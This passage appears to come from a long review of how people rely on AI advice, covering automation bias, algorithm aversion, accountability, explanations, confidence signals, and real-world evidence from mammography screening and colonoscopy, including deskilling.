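Even if the objection is right and a colleague could also have misled the physicians in the trial, their answers were still worse, and their patients would have been no better off. But a court or hospital should then compare relying on AI with relying on a colleague. Doctors rely on each other's opinions every day, often reasonably. Relying on equally reliable AI advice could also be reasonable, although a chatbot, unlike a colleague, can't be held accountable for a mistaken opinion.

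### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Someone who cannot check a particular AI tool's answer can still watch how the tool's answers turn out. In two experiments with a total of 223 participants, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*) tested whether physicians do this.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered, so they could have noticed that the labels made no difference.

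Most did not. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. They rated it 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero.

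Physicians also made the labels harder to test by following them. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, far too few to show what happens without the drug. Both ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70, and 70 percent of treated patients recovered, so some physicians may have just reported the recovery rate. But that cannot explain the gap of about 20 points between the two labels, because treated patients recovered equally often under both.

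Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been acting sensibly. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, they knew nothing about the disease, and medicine trains doctors to respect established classifications. A doctor who abandoned a well-tested classification after seeing 60 patients would often be wrong. This is a good defence of the physicians' decisions to treat, but a weaker one of their final ratings of how well the drug had worked.

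The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a person. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI. The two sets of participants differed, but the result fits the objection that people have trouble discarding wrong information wherever it comes from.

This is perhaps the most worrying of these results for people who rely on AI as a prosthesis, because their main remaining check is to judge the tool by its record. These physicians did that badly even with immediate and perfectly accurate feedback, and in real practice outcomes arrive months later or not at all. It would make more sense for a hospital or developer to collect outcomes across thousands of patients, including those whose doctors went against the recommendation.

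### Soldiers and recruiters

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report a military experiment in which wrong advice had a much smaller effect. They gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and to 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant first identified the target alone, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

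The figures are probably low partly because everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas in the experiments with radiologists and with the invented drug, the advice came first. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage over the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single course at a selective academy and may have differed from the public in other ways.

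*BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with the help of a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. A biased recommendation is harder to recognise than an invented court judgment because a recruiter has no right answer to look up.

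*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes another recruitment experiment, in which a better AI made experienced recruiters worse. They benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters. The usual explanation is that people stop paying attention when a tool is nearly always right, which the researchers called "falling asleep at the wheel". If this happens generally, human review becomes less valuable as an AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

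### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. Algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to use a machine's advice, can be just as dangerous as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

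*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, from October 2026, found that clinicians were usually wrong when they rejected an AI's diagnosis. They diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 31.7% of their final diagnoses were correct. Otology professors rejected the AI more often than residents did, but even they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

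The AI helped these clinicians a great deal. After seeing its answer, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, they switched even though their first diagnosis matched the AI's.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always led to the right decision and rejecting a correct one always led to a wrong decision, the catch rate would be 50% and the false override rate about 17%. By the formula in the previous section, review would then reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 25% of the time. A hospital would have little reason to buy a tool that was wrong that often. The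 25% figure is only rough, because the sample was small and the assumption is crude.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good tool without openly rejecting it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model performed strongly on its own.

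Rejecting advice is not always a mistake. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations and that in one study some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed better at picking out useful facts that the algorithm did not have. But the study covered only 62 judges, and a systematic review discussed in *Man and machine* rated more than half the studies it examined as having a serious risk of bias.

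### Are two heads better than one?

Individual experiments disagree, so it helps to combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. The largest, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. It found that people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

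But on average, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The same authors found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 analysis, a judgment task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

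This average combines very different results. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Teams also tended to perform worse on decisions and better on creating content. A human-in-the-loop requirement may therefore improve accuracy where the reviewer is better than the AI at the task and reduce it where the AI is better.

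The newer figures warrant some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 results that Vaccaro and colleagues combined included a test of the AI alone, and results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, while the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Still, mistakes by those agents are unlikely to explain the basic pattern, because it agrees with the 2024 analysis.

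*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even on problems the AI could not solve alone. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found a gain when they compared the team with the person alone. In the 2026 paper, the gains came when people could have a two-way exchange with the AI, for example by asking it questions. In a separate set of data where the AI only gave advice, teams gained nothing on problems the AI got wrong. A radiologist who sees an outline on a scan is also only getting advice, unless the software lets her question it.

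Experiments may also understate how well people would do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in studies that gave it, though the evidence was tentative. The physicians with the invented drug received this feedback and learned little from it, so feedback alone is probably not enough.

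### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments used vignettes or single images. A doctor reading a vignette cannot re-examine the patient or order another test, steps that catch some errors in practice. Participants also cannot harm a patient or lose their licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so results obtained when nobody is accountable for the decision may not hold when somebody is. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that workers did not mechanically follow the algorithm.

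The high rate of planted errors is a larger problem. The advice was wrong or missing on 12% of events in Skitka's experiment, on 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and on half the vignettes for one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Few hospitals would keep a tool that failed this often. Frequent errors should also make people more suspicious of the advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

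The experiments could therefore understate the share of errors people accept while greatly overstating the number of bad decisions. Suppose people in an experiment accept half the errors of a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. They would make 150 bad decisions in 1,000. If people outside the experiment accept 90% of the errors of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, they would make 18.

Many samples were small, with nine readers in the aneurysm experiment and 13 doctors in the simulated consultations. The models were also old: GPT-4o is far behind current systems, and the radiologists who graded mammograms had no AI at all. The finding that people tend to accept plausible wrong advice will probably still hold as models change, because it is about people. The comparison between a human-AI team and an AI alone is less likely to hold, because the human will less often be the stronger party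 as models improve.

Nearly all the participants could do the task without AI, because researchers needed their unaided performance for comparison. The results therefore apply well to decision aids but poorly to prostheses. With blind users, the rate at which they caught the AI's errors would mostly measure their blindness, so a useful experiment would have to test whether they asked for help when they had reason to.

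## Experiments on what makes people check AI advice

People who can check an AI's answer may decide that it isn't worth the effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea. They found that people used an AI's explanations more often when good performance earned them more, and that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Accountability should increase the gain, and explanations and confidence signals should reduce the effort.

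### Having to justify a decision

To test accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias, according to *Check the box!* (2023), a later experiment on hiring.

People may follow a computer aid's wrong advice partly because the aid makes them feel less responsible. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a strong correlation of 0.66). But the students reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

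Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots of airline-type "glass-cockpit" aircraft accountable and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Pilots already have their licence and passengers to think about, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add little.

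*Check the box!* tested an instruction closer to a legal duty. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening the applicants' details. One group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

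These participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group, at 3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale. Yet they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. The paper suggests that accountability works when people answer for how they decide rather than for the outcome. That explanation fits this experiment poorly, because participants were told they would be asked about their reasoning. The paper also suggests, more convincingly, that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt watched too. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) also found no benefit from reminding people of their responsibility. In its hiring experiment, the reminder did not change how much searching for information improved people's choices.

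Financial penalties are a simpler way to make errors matter. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on half the reviews sampled. Some workers received fixed pay. Others could lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on one set of reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on another.

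In an experiment, 85 people judged whether reviews were real or fake with the help of AI advice. With 80 cents at stake, people switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay, but were no better at resisting wrong advice. With ten cents at stake, they were worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay. Final accuracy was 49% with bonuses and 48% without, about what guessing would achieve, so participants apparently could not tell fake reviews from real ones with or without bonuses.

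Findings from wider psychological research on accountability are also mixed. Lerner (2003) reviews when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know who will judge them. If they learn of it afterwards, they can only defend the decision, and if they know what the audience thinks, they can aim to please it.

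Liability partly fits this description. A doctor knows in advance that a court might examine a decision, but not which judge or jury would do so. Negligence also depends on how the doctor behaved, not only on how the patient fared. But a lawsuit is unlikely in any one case and would come years later, and an insurer would usually pay. People in experiments expect to explain themselves almost immediately. The pilots and the hiring experiment give little reason to think that reminding professionals that they are responsible would make them check more.

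Liability can also discourage people from disagreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, says in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists fear having a mistaken disagreement used against them, which may lead to unnecessary scans or tests for the patient. Haduong and Smith also cite a survey in which the pressure of responsibility led managers to rely on AI less appropriately. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment registered to run until December 2027, directly varies accountability for AI errors in a task about forecasting product demand.

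Accountability slows people down even when it works. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy took longer and shared more with the agent, so accountability can make people more cooperative with an AI as well as more suspicious of it.

### Deciding first, or having to wait

A hospital can also require doctors to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information a person sees. The West Point cadets answered before seeing the advice and rarely followed it when it was wrong, but no group in that experiment saw the advice first, so the effect of the order is unknown.

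People who decide first can anchor on their own answer too. Haduong and Smith's participants also decided first, and those on fixed pay changed only 11.6% of their answers after seeing the advice. They probably disagreed with the AI far more often than that, since they and the AI were each right about half the time. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites research in which computer suggestions improved diagnoses if they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little good afterwards.

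Answering first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice. If the extra advice they reject is mostly correct, they end up less accurate. Answering first also saves no time compared with having no AI, because the doctor does the whole task unaided and then reads the AI's answer.

Designs that make people stop and think are known as cognitive forcing. Some require people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and others impose a delay before the advice appears. According to Haduong and Smith, Rastogi and colleagues found that a delay reduced anchoring. A 30-second delay on each of 60 scans takes half an hour out of a radiologist's day. Delaying the advice only in doubtful cases would take less time, but someone would have to identify those cases.

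A third version shows the AI's answer only on request. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) suggests that the people who most need to think for themselves may request the answer without much thought. People who tend to leave decisions to others were more likely to ask for ChatGPT's decision and spent less time on its explanation.

### Explanations

If the AI gives its reasons, a user with the right knowledge can look for a mistake in them instead of starting from scratch. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, known as a chain-of-thought explanation.

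Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no AI.

| What GPT-4 gave | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | Followed GPT-4 when it was right |
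|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. It did help compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, which may have made radiologists feel that the answer had to be one of the five. But radiologists who saw only one diagnosis, without reasoning, rejected wrong ones about as often as those who also saw the reasoning. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning helped mainly because radiologists accepted more correct answers and GPT-4 gave more of them.

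Another result gives reason to doubt that they were checking the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by a faulty explanation, 94% of their answers matched that diagnosis, compared with 91% when the explanation was sound. But they may have recognised the right diagnosis without needing the explanation.

The advantage of chain-of-thought explanations remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help differed most. The figures for wrong advice also rest on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 with chain of thought and five with the bare diagnosis.

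The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone, so they added about half a minute of reading per case. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. Some of the benefit may therefore come from spending longer on each case.

Other experiments show that explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on decisions about tutoring, written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. Haduong and Smith also saw over-reliance increase when they added explanations. The title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes another problem, which is that people make less use of what they know and the AI does not. This could matter a great deal when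 a doctor has met the patient and noticed things the AI has no record of.

An explanation's value also depends on whether it is true. Spitzer and colleagues note that a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Language models are also very good at giving reasons that sound sensible. A doctor can still compare those reasons with the scan, but someone without the doctor's knowledge can judge only how sensible they sound.

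### Warnings and training

Telling people to check is easy, but it often doesn't work. In her experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the computer's instructions and others that they must. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt significantly reduced errors.

A third group learned how people over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. A few extra minutes of teaching therefore raised the share of wrong instructions caught from 36% to 57%. The teaching had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because people can check a wrong instruction, but when the aid gives none they have to keep watching everything, as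 would the radiologist whose software outlined nothing.

In *Check the box!*, a warning that similar systems make errors led people to check more. On the first job, those who read it opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with eight in the control group. They chose slightly more suitable applicants, 4.39 out of five against 4.10, but the difference could be due to chance. They were also more satisfied with their decisions. The task was easy, which left little room for improvement, and people who checked more tended to choose better. Still, an employer who measured only clicks or satisfaction would have missed that the warning did not clearly improve people's choices.

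People may be more likely to check an aid's advice after experiencing its errors than after hearing about them. *Check the box!* describes earlier studies in which people whose aid failed during training relied on it less later. They may also have rejected more correct advice.

*Check the box!* proposes that employers plant errors in the system and point them out when users miss them. Planting an error in one case in 50 would add about 2% to the work, and the employer would learn how many errors its reviewers catch. A hospital would have to make sure that no planted error affected a patient's treatment.

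### Confidence signals

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that show them how certain the model is. Showing certainty could save a lot of time. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as doubtful, including 40 of the errors. A reviewer who checks only those 200 does a fifth of the work and sees four-fifths of the errors. The other ten errors become harder to catch, because the reviewer has less reason to check cases the AI didn't mark as doubtful.

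Qazi and colleagues built their second trial, in 2026, around signals of this kind. In it, 72 physicians diagnose six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contain errors. The remedy is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. It states the model's baseline accuracy, so that physicians start with a realistic idea of how often the model fails. It also colour-codes each recommendation by how much confidence it deserves, so that they know which ones to check more carefully.

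The nudge's two parts, a baseline figure and a colour, could have opposite effects. A high baseline figure may reassure physicians just when the colour ought to worry them. A figure from ordinary testing would also be a poor guide to these six vignettes, since half of them contain errors. Comparing physicians who receive the nudge with those who don't cannot show which part made the difference, because the nudge combines both.

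A nudge like this also has to be judged by its effect when the AI's recommendation is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises scores by ten points on vignettes with errors and lowers them by four on vignettes without errors. If half the vignettes contain errors, the average rises by three points. In a clinic where only 5% of recommendations contain errors, the same nudge would lower the average by 3.3 points, because the four-point loss would apply to 95% of cases.

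Colours that show confidence in the AI's advice take almost no time to read, and a doctor needs to slow down only for the doubtful cases. They are less useful if the confidence estimate comes from the model that gave the advice, because a confident mistake will get a reassuring colour.

### When the user cannot check

Confidence signals are also useful to people who rely on AI as a prosthesis. The landlady cannot see the floor, but if her app reports low confidence about something near the bed, she can ask a neighbour. A step-by-step explanation of what the app detected would help her much less, and making her describe the room first would be pointless. Accountability can give her a reason to ask for help, but it does not make her able to check the floor herself.

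She could also use a second AI system. Suppose each system is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the first system makes 50 errors, and the second disagrees with it on about 47 of them. The second also wrongly disagrees in about 47 cases where the first is right. She would then need to ask a person about only the roughly 95 cases where the systems disagree, which include nearly all of the first system's errors.

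In practice, the two systems' errors are likely to be related. If both get the same dark photograph, both may miss the glass. If the second system shares half of the first's errors and gives the same wrong answer each time, those 25 errors produce no disagreement. Taking a second photograph from another angle, with the lights on, may help more than sending the first one to another app.

A second person also has to be independent. Skitka's pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, but both members saw the same computer instructions, and the co-pilot was also doing 75 multiplication problems. A neighbour who looks at the floor before hearing the app's description offers a much better check, but has to be at home and have a few minutes to spare.

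Testing the tool in advance takes longer, but the result applies to every later use. The landlady can do some of this testing herself by putting a drinking glass on the floor, photographing the room and checking whether the app mentions the glass. If the app mentions it in 20 out of 20 photographs, she can be about 95% confident that it misses such a glass less than 15% of the time, provided the photographs resemble those she will take later. To show a miss rate below 1%, she would need about 300 photographs without a miss, and broken glass is harder to see than a whole drinking glass. A user can identify a bad app this way, but realistically its maker or an independent tester would have to show that an app is good enough.

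## What AI in everyday use shows about reliance and lost skill

In an experiment, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they can count how many of those errors people catch. A hospital doesn't know in advance which of its software's results are wrong. If the software wrongly calls a scan normal and the radiologist agrees, nobody finds out until a tumour appears, perhaps two years later.

Everyday use can show things that vignettes can't, because the tool fails at its real rate, a wrong decision can hurt somebody, and users have had months to form habits. But doctors often choose when to use the tool, so a difference between cases with and without AI may come from that choice. In one German study, some radiologists used AI mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal, so the scans they read without it included more of the cancers.

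### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists using AI have done well. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, the standard practice there. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and rated each scan's risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading.

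The final results, published in January 2026, include the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

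The benefit of the extra detection is less certain. Radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, but they would still raise the measured sensitivity, which counts every cancer found. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

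MASAI doesn't give a catch rate either, because it compares two complete ways of working. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says her team is running the same software on the control group's scans. That should show how radiologists read scans that the AI rates as low-risk when they haven't seen its rating.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. The study followed 461,818 women in Germany, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using AI. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. It gave alerts on the most suspicious scans only after the radiologist had read them and found nothing. After adjustment for who read which scans, radiologists found 6.7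 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Some of the authors work for the software's maker.

The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but the normal tags may have caused some omission errors. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans that the AI had neither tagged nor flagged. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 13 per 100,000. The software had also rated the control group's scans, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it rated normal, or 23 per 100,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found 36, so the tags may have led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, far fewer than the alerts helped them find. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at tagged scans, but with numbers this small and no random assignment, the gap could also be due to chance or to differences between the women.

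Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these figures, because the number of cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed is unknown. The false override rate can be calculated. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women for further tests although the AI had tagged their scans as normal, and 1,885 of those women had no cancer diagnosis. That is about 1.2% of the tagged scans, or 94 unnecessary recalls for every cancer caught. Many women would accept those recalls, since a recall may mean an anxious week and a missed cancer can be fatal, but a simple count of errors would make the radiologists' review look harmful because it treats both errors as equal.

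Radiologists can also be too reluctant to follow the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, in which a Scottish screening service rechecked any scan that its readers had cleared but the AI had flagged. The table covers scans that the AI flagged but a human reader did not.

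| Study | AI flags that led to a recall | Recalls that found cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 24% | 38% | 91 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| GEMINI | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |

The German radiologists had good reason to accept more flags, because their software flagged only the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. The Scottish software flagged 12% of scans that two people had already cleared.

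In ScreenTrustCAD, 14.2% of flags from one radiologist alone led to a recall, three times the rate for flags from the AI alone. Only 3.4% of the recalls prompted by a radiologist's flag found cancer, or about five cancers per 1,000 flags, half as many as from the AI's flags. The radiologists may have trusted each other too much or the AI too little, although the AI may also have flagged less obvious signs.

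*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined how many dismissed AI flags were correct, using old scans from 45,602 British women whose later history was known. AI replaced the second reader, and pairs of human readers reviewed the disputed cases. The pairs dismissed 93 correct AI flags, 80 of them for cancers that doctors had originally found only between screenings or at the next one. But they also had to dismiss many false alarms. At least one reader or the AI had flagged 11.8% of the women without cancer for recall, and the review cut this to 3.2%. The AI was also sometimes right by luck. In 36 of the 84 dismissed cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had not marked the right place.

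A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag leaves a record that may look bad later. In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. If a woman whose flag was dismissed that quickly turns out to have cancer, her file will show that the AI flagged her scan and that people dismissed the flag almost at once. But the Scottish readers dismissed 1,290 flags, more than half of them because an older scan showed no notable change, and most of those decisions were probably right. A fairer test would be whether other competent readers would have dismissed the same flag. The screening service should answer for how sensitive it made the software, since that affects how many false alarms its staff have to review.

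### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

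Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors find adenomas without AI after it has been introduced for colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination, a design that Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, or 60 fewer per 1,000.

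If AI caused the decline, this is deskilling. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the decline. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill they still used on some days.

One of the study's own figures is a further reason for doubt. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the adenoma detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same centres had achieved without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have lost so much skill that even AI couldn't make up for it. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which could have lowered detection both with and without AI even if no doctor had lost any skill.

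Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and have called for trials. They also point out that earlier trials will have made AI look better than it is if doctors in the control groups had lost skill by using AI on other days. In the Polish data, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than the doctors' unaided detection in the later period, but 3.1 points lower than their unaided detection before AI arrived.

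A study from Japan found no decline in doctors' ability to detect adenomas without AI. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had already been finding adenomas in at least 25% of examinations got better, even when they worked without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. The study included no beginners, and its team included developers of the AI. Still, it followed doctors for much longer than the Polish study did, and it is at least as good a guide for experienced doctors.

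In both studies, doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, so neither can show what happens to doctors who use it every time. The largest recent study doesn't settle this either. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals and found that AI helped doctors at every level of skill (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). But that result is about how doctors perform with AI, and they could have improved with it while getting worse without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial using a quality measure from Norway's national registry, notes that evidence on the long-term effect is still scarce.

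Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may stop searching every frame and pay more attention to covering the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe when the AI is absent or misleading and the hospital has not preserved the skills doctors then need. They propose that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule practice with the AI off.

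If this practice involves real patients, doctors will miss some adenomas that AI would have helped them find. Suppose AI finds adenomas in ten more patients per 100, and a hospital switches it off for one colonoscopy in ten. Doctors would then miss one more case per 100 colonoscopies. Suppose also that without practice their unaided detection rate would fall by six percentage points, and that the AI is unavailable 1% of the time. The lost skill would lead to only 0.06 more missed cases per 100. Preparing for rare breakdowns therefore can't justify that much practice on patients, though using simulated cases would avoid the problem.

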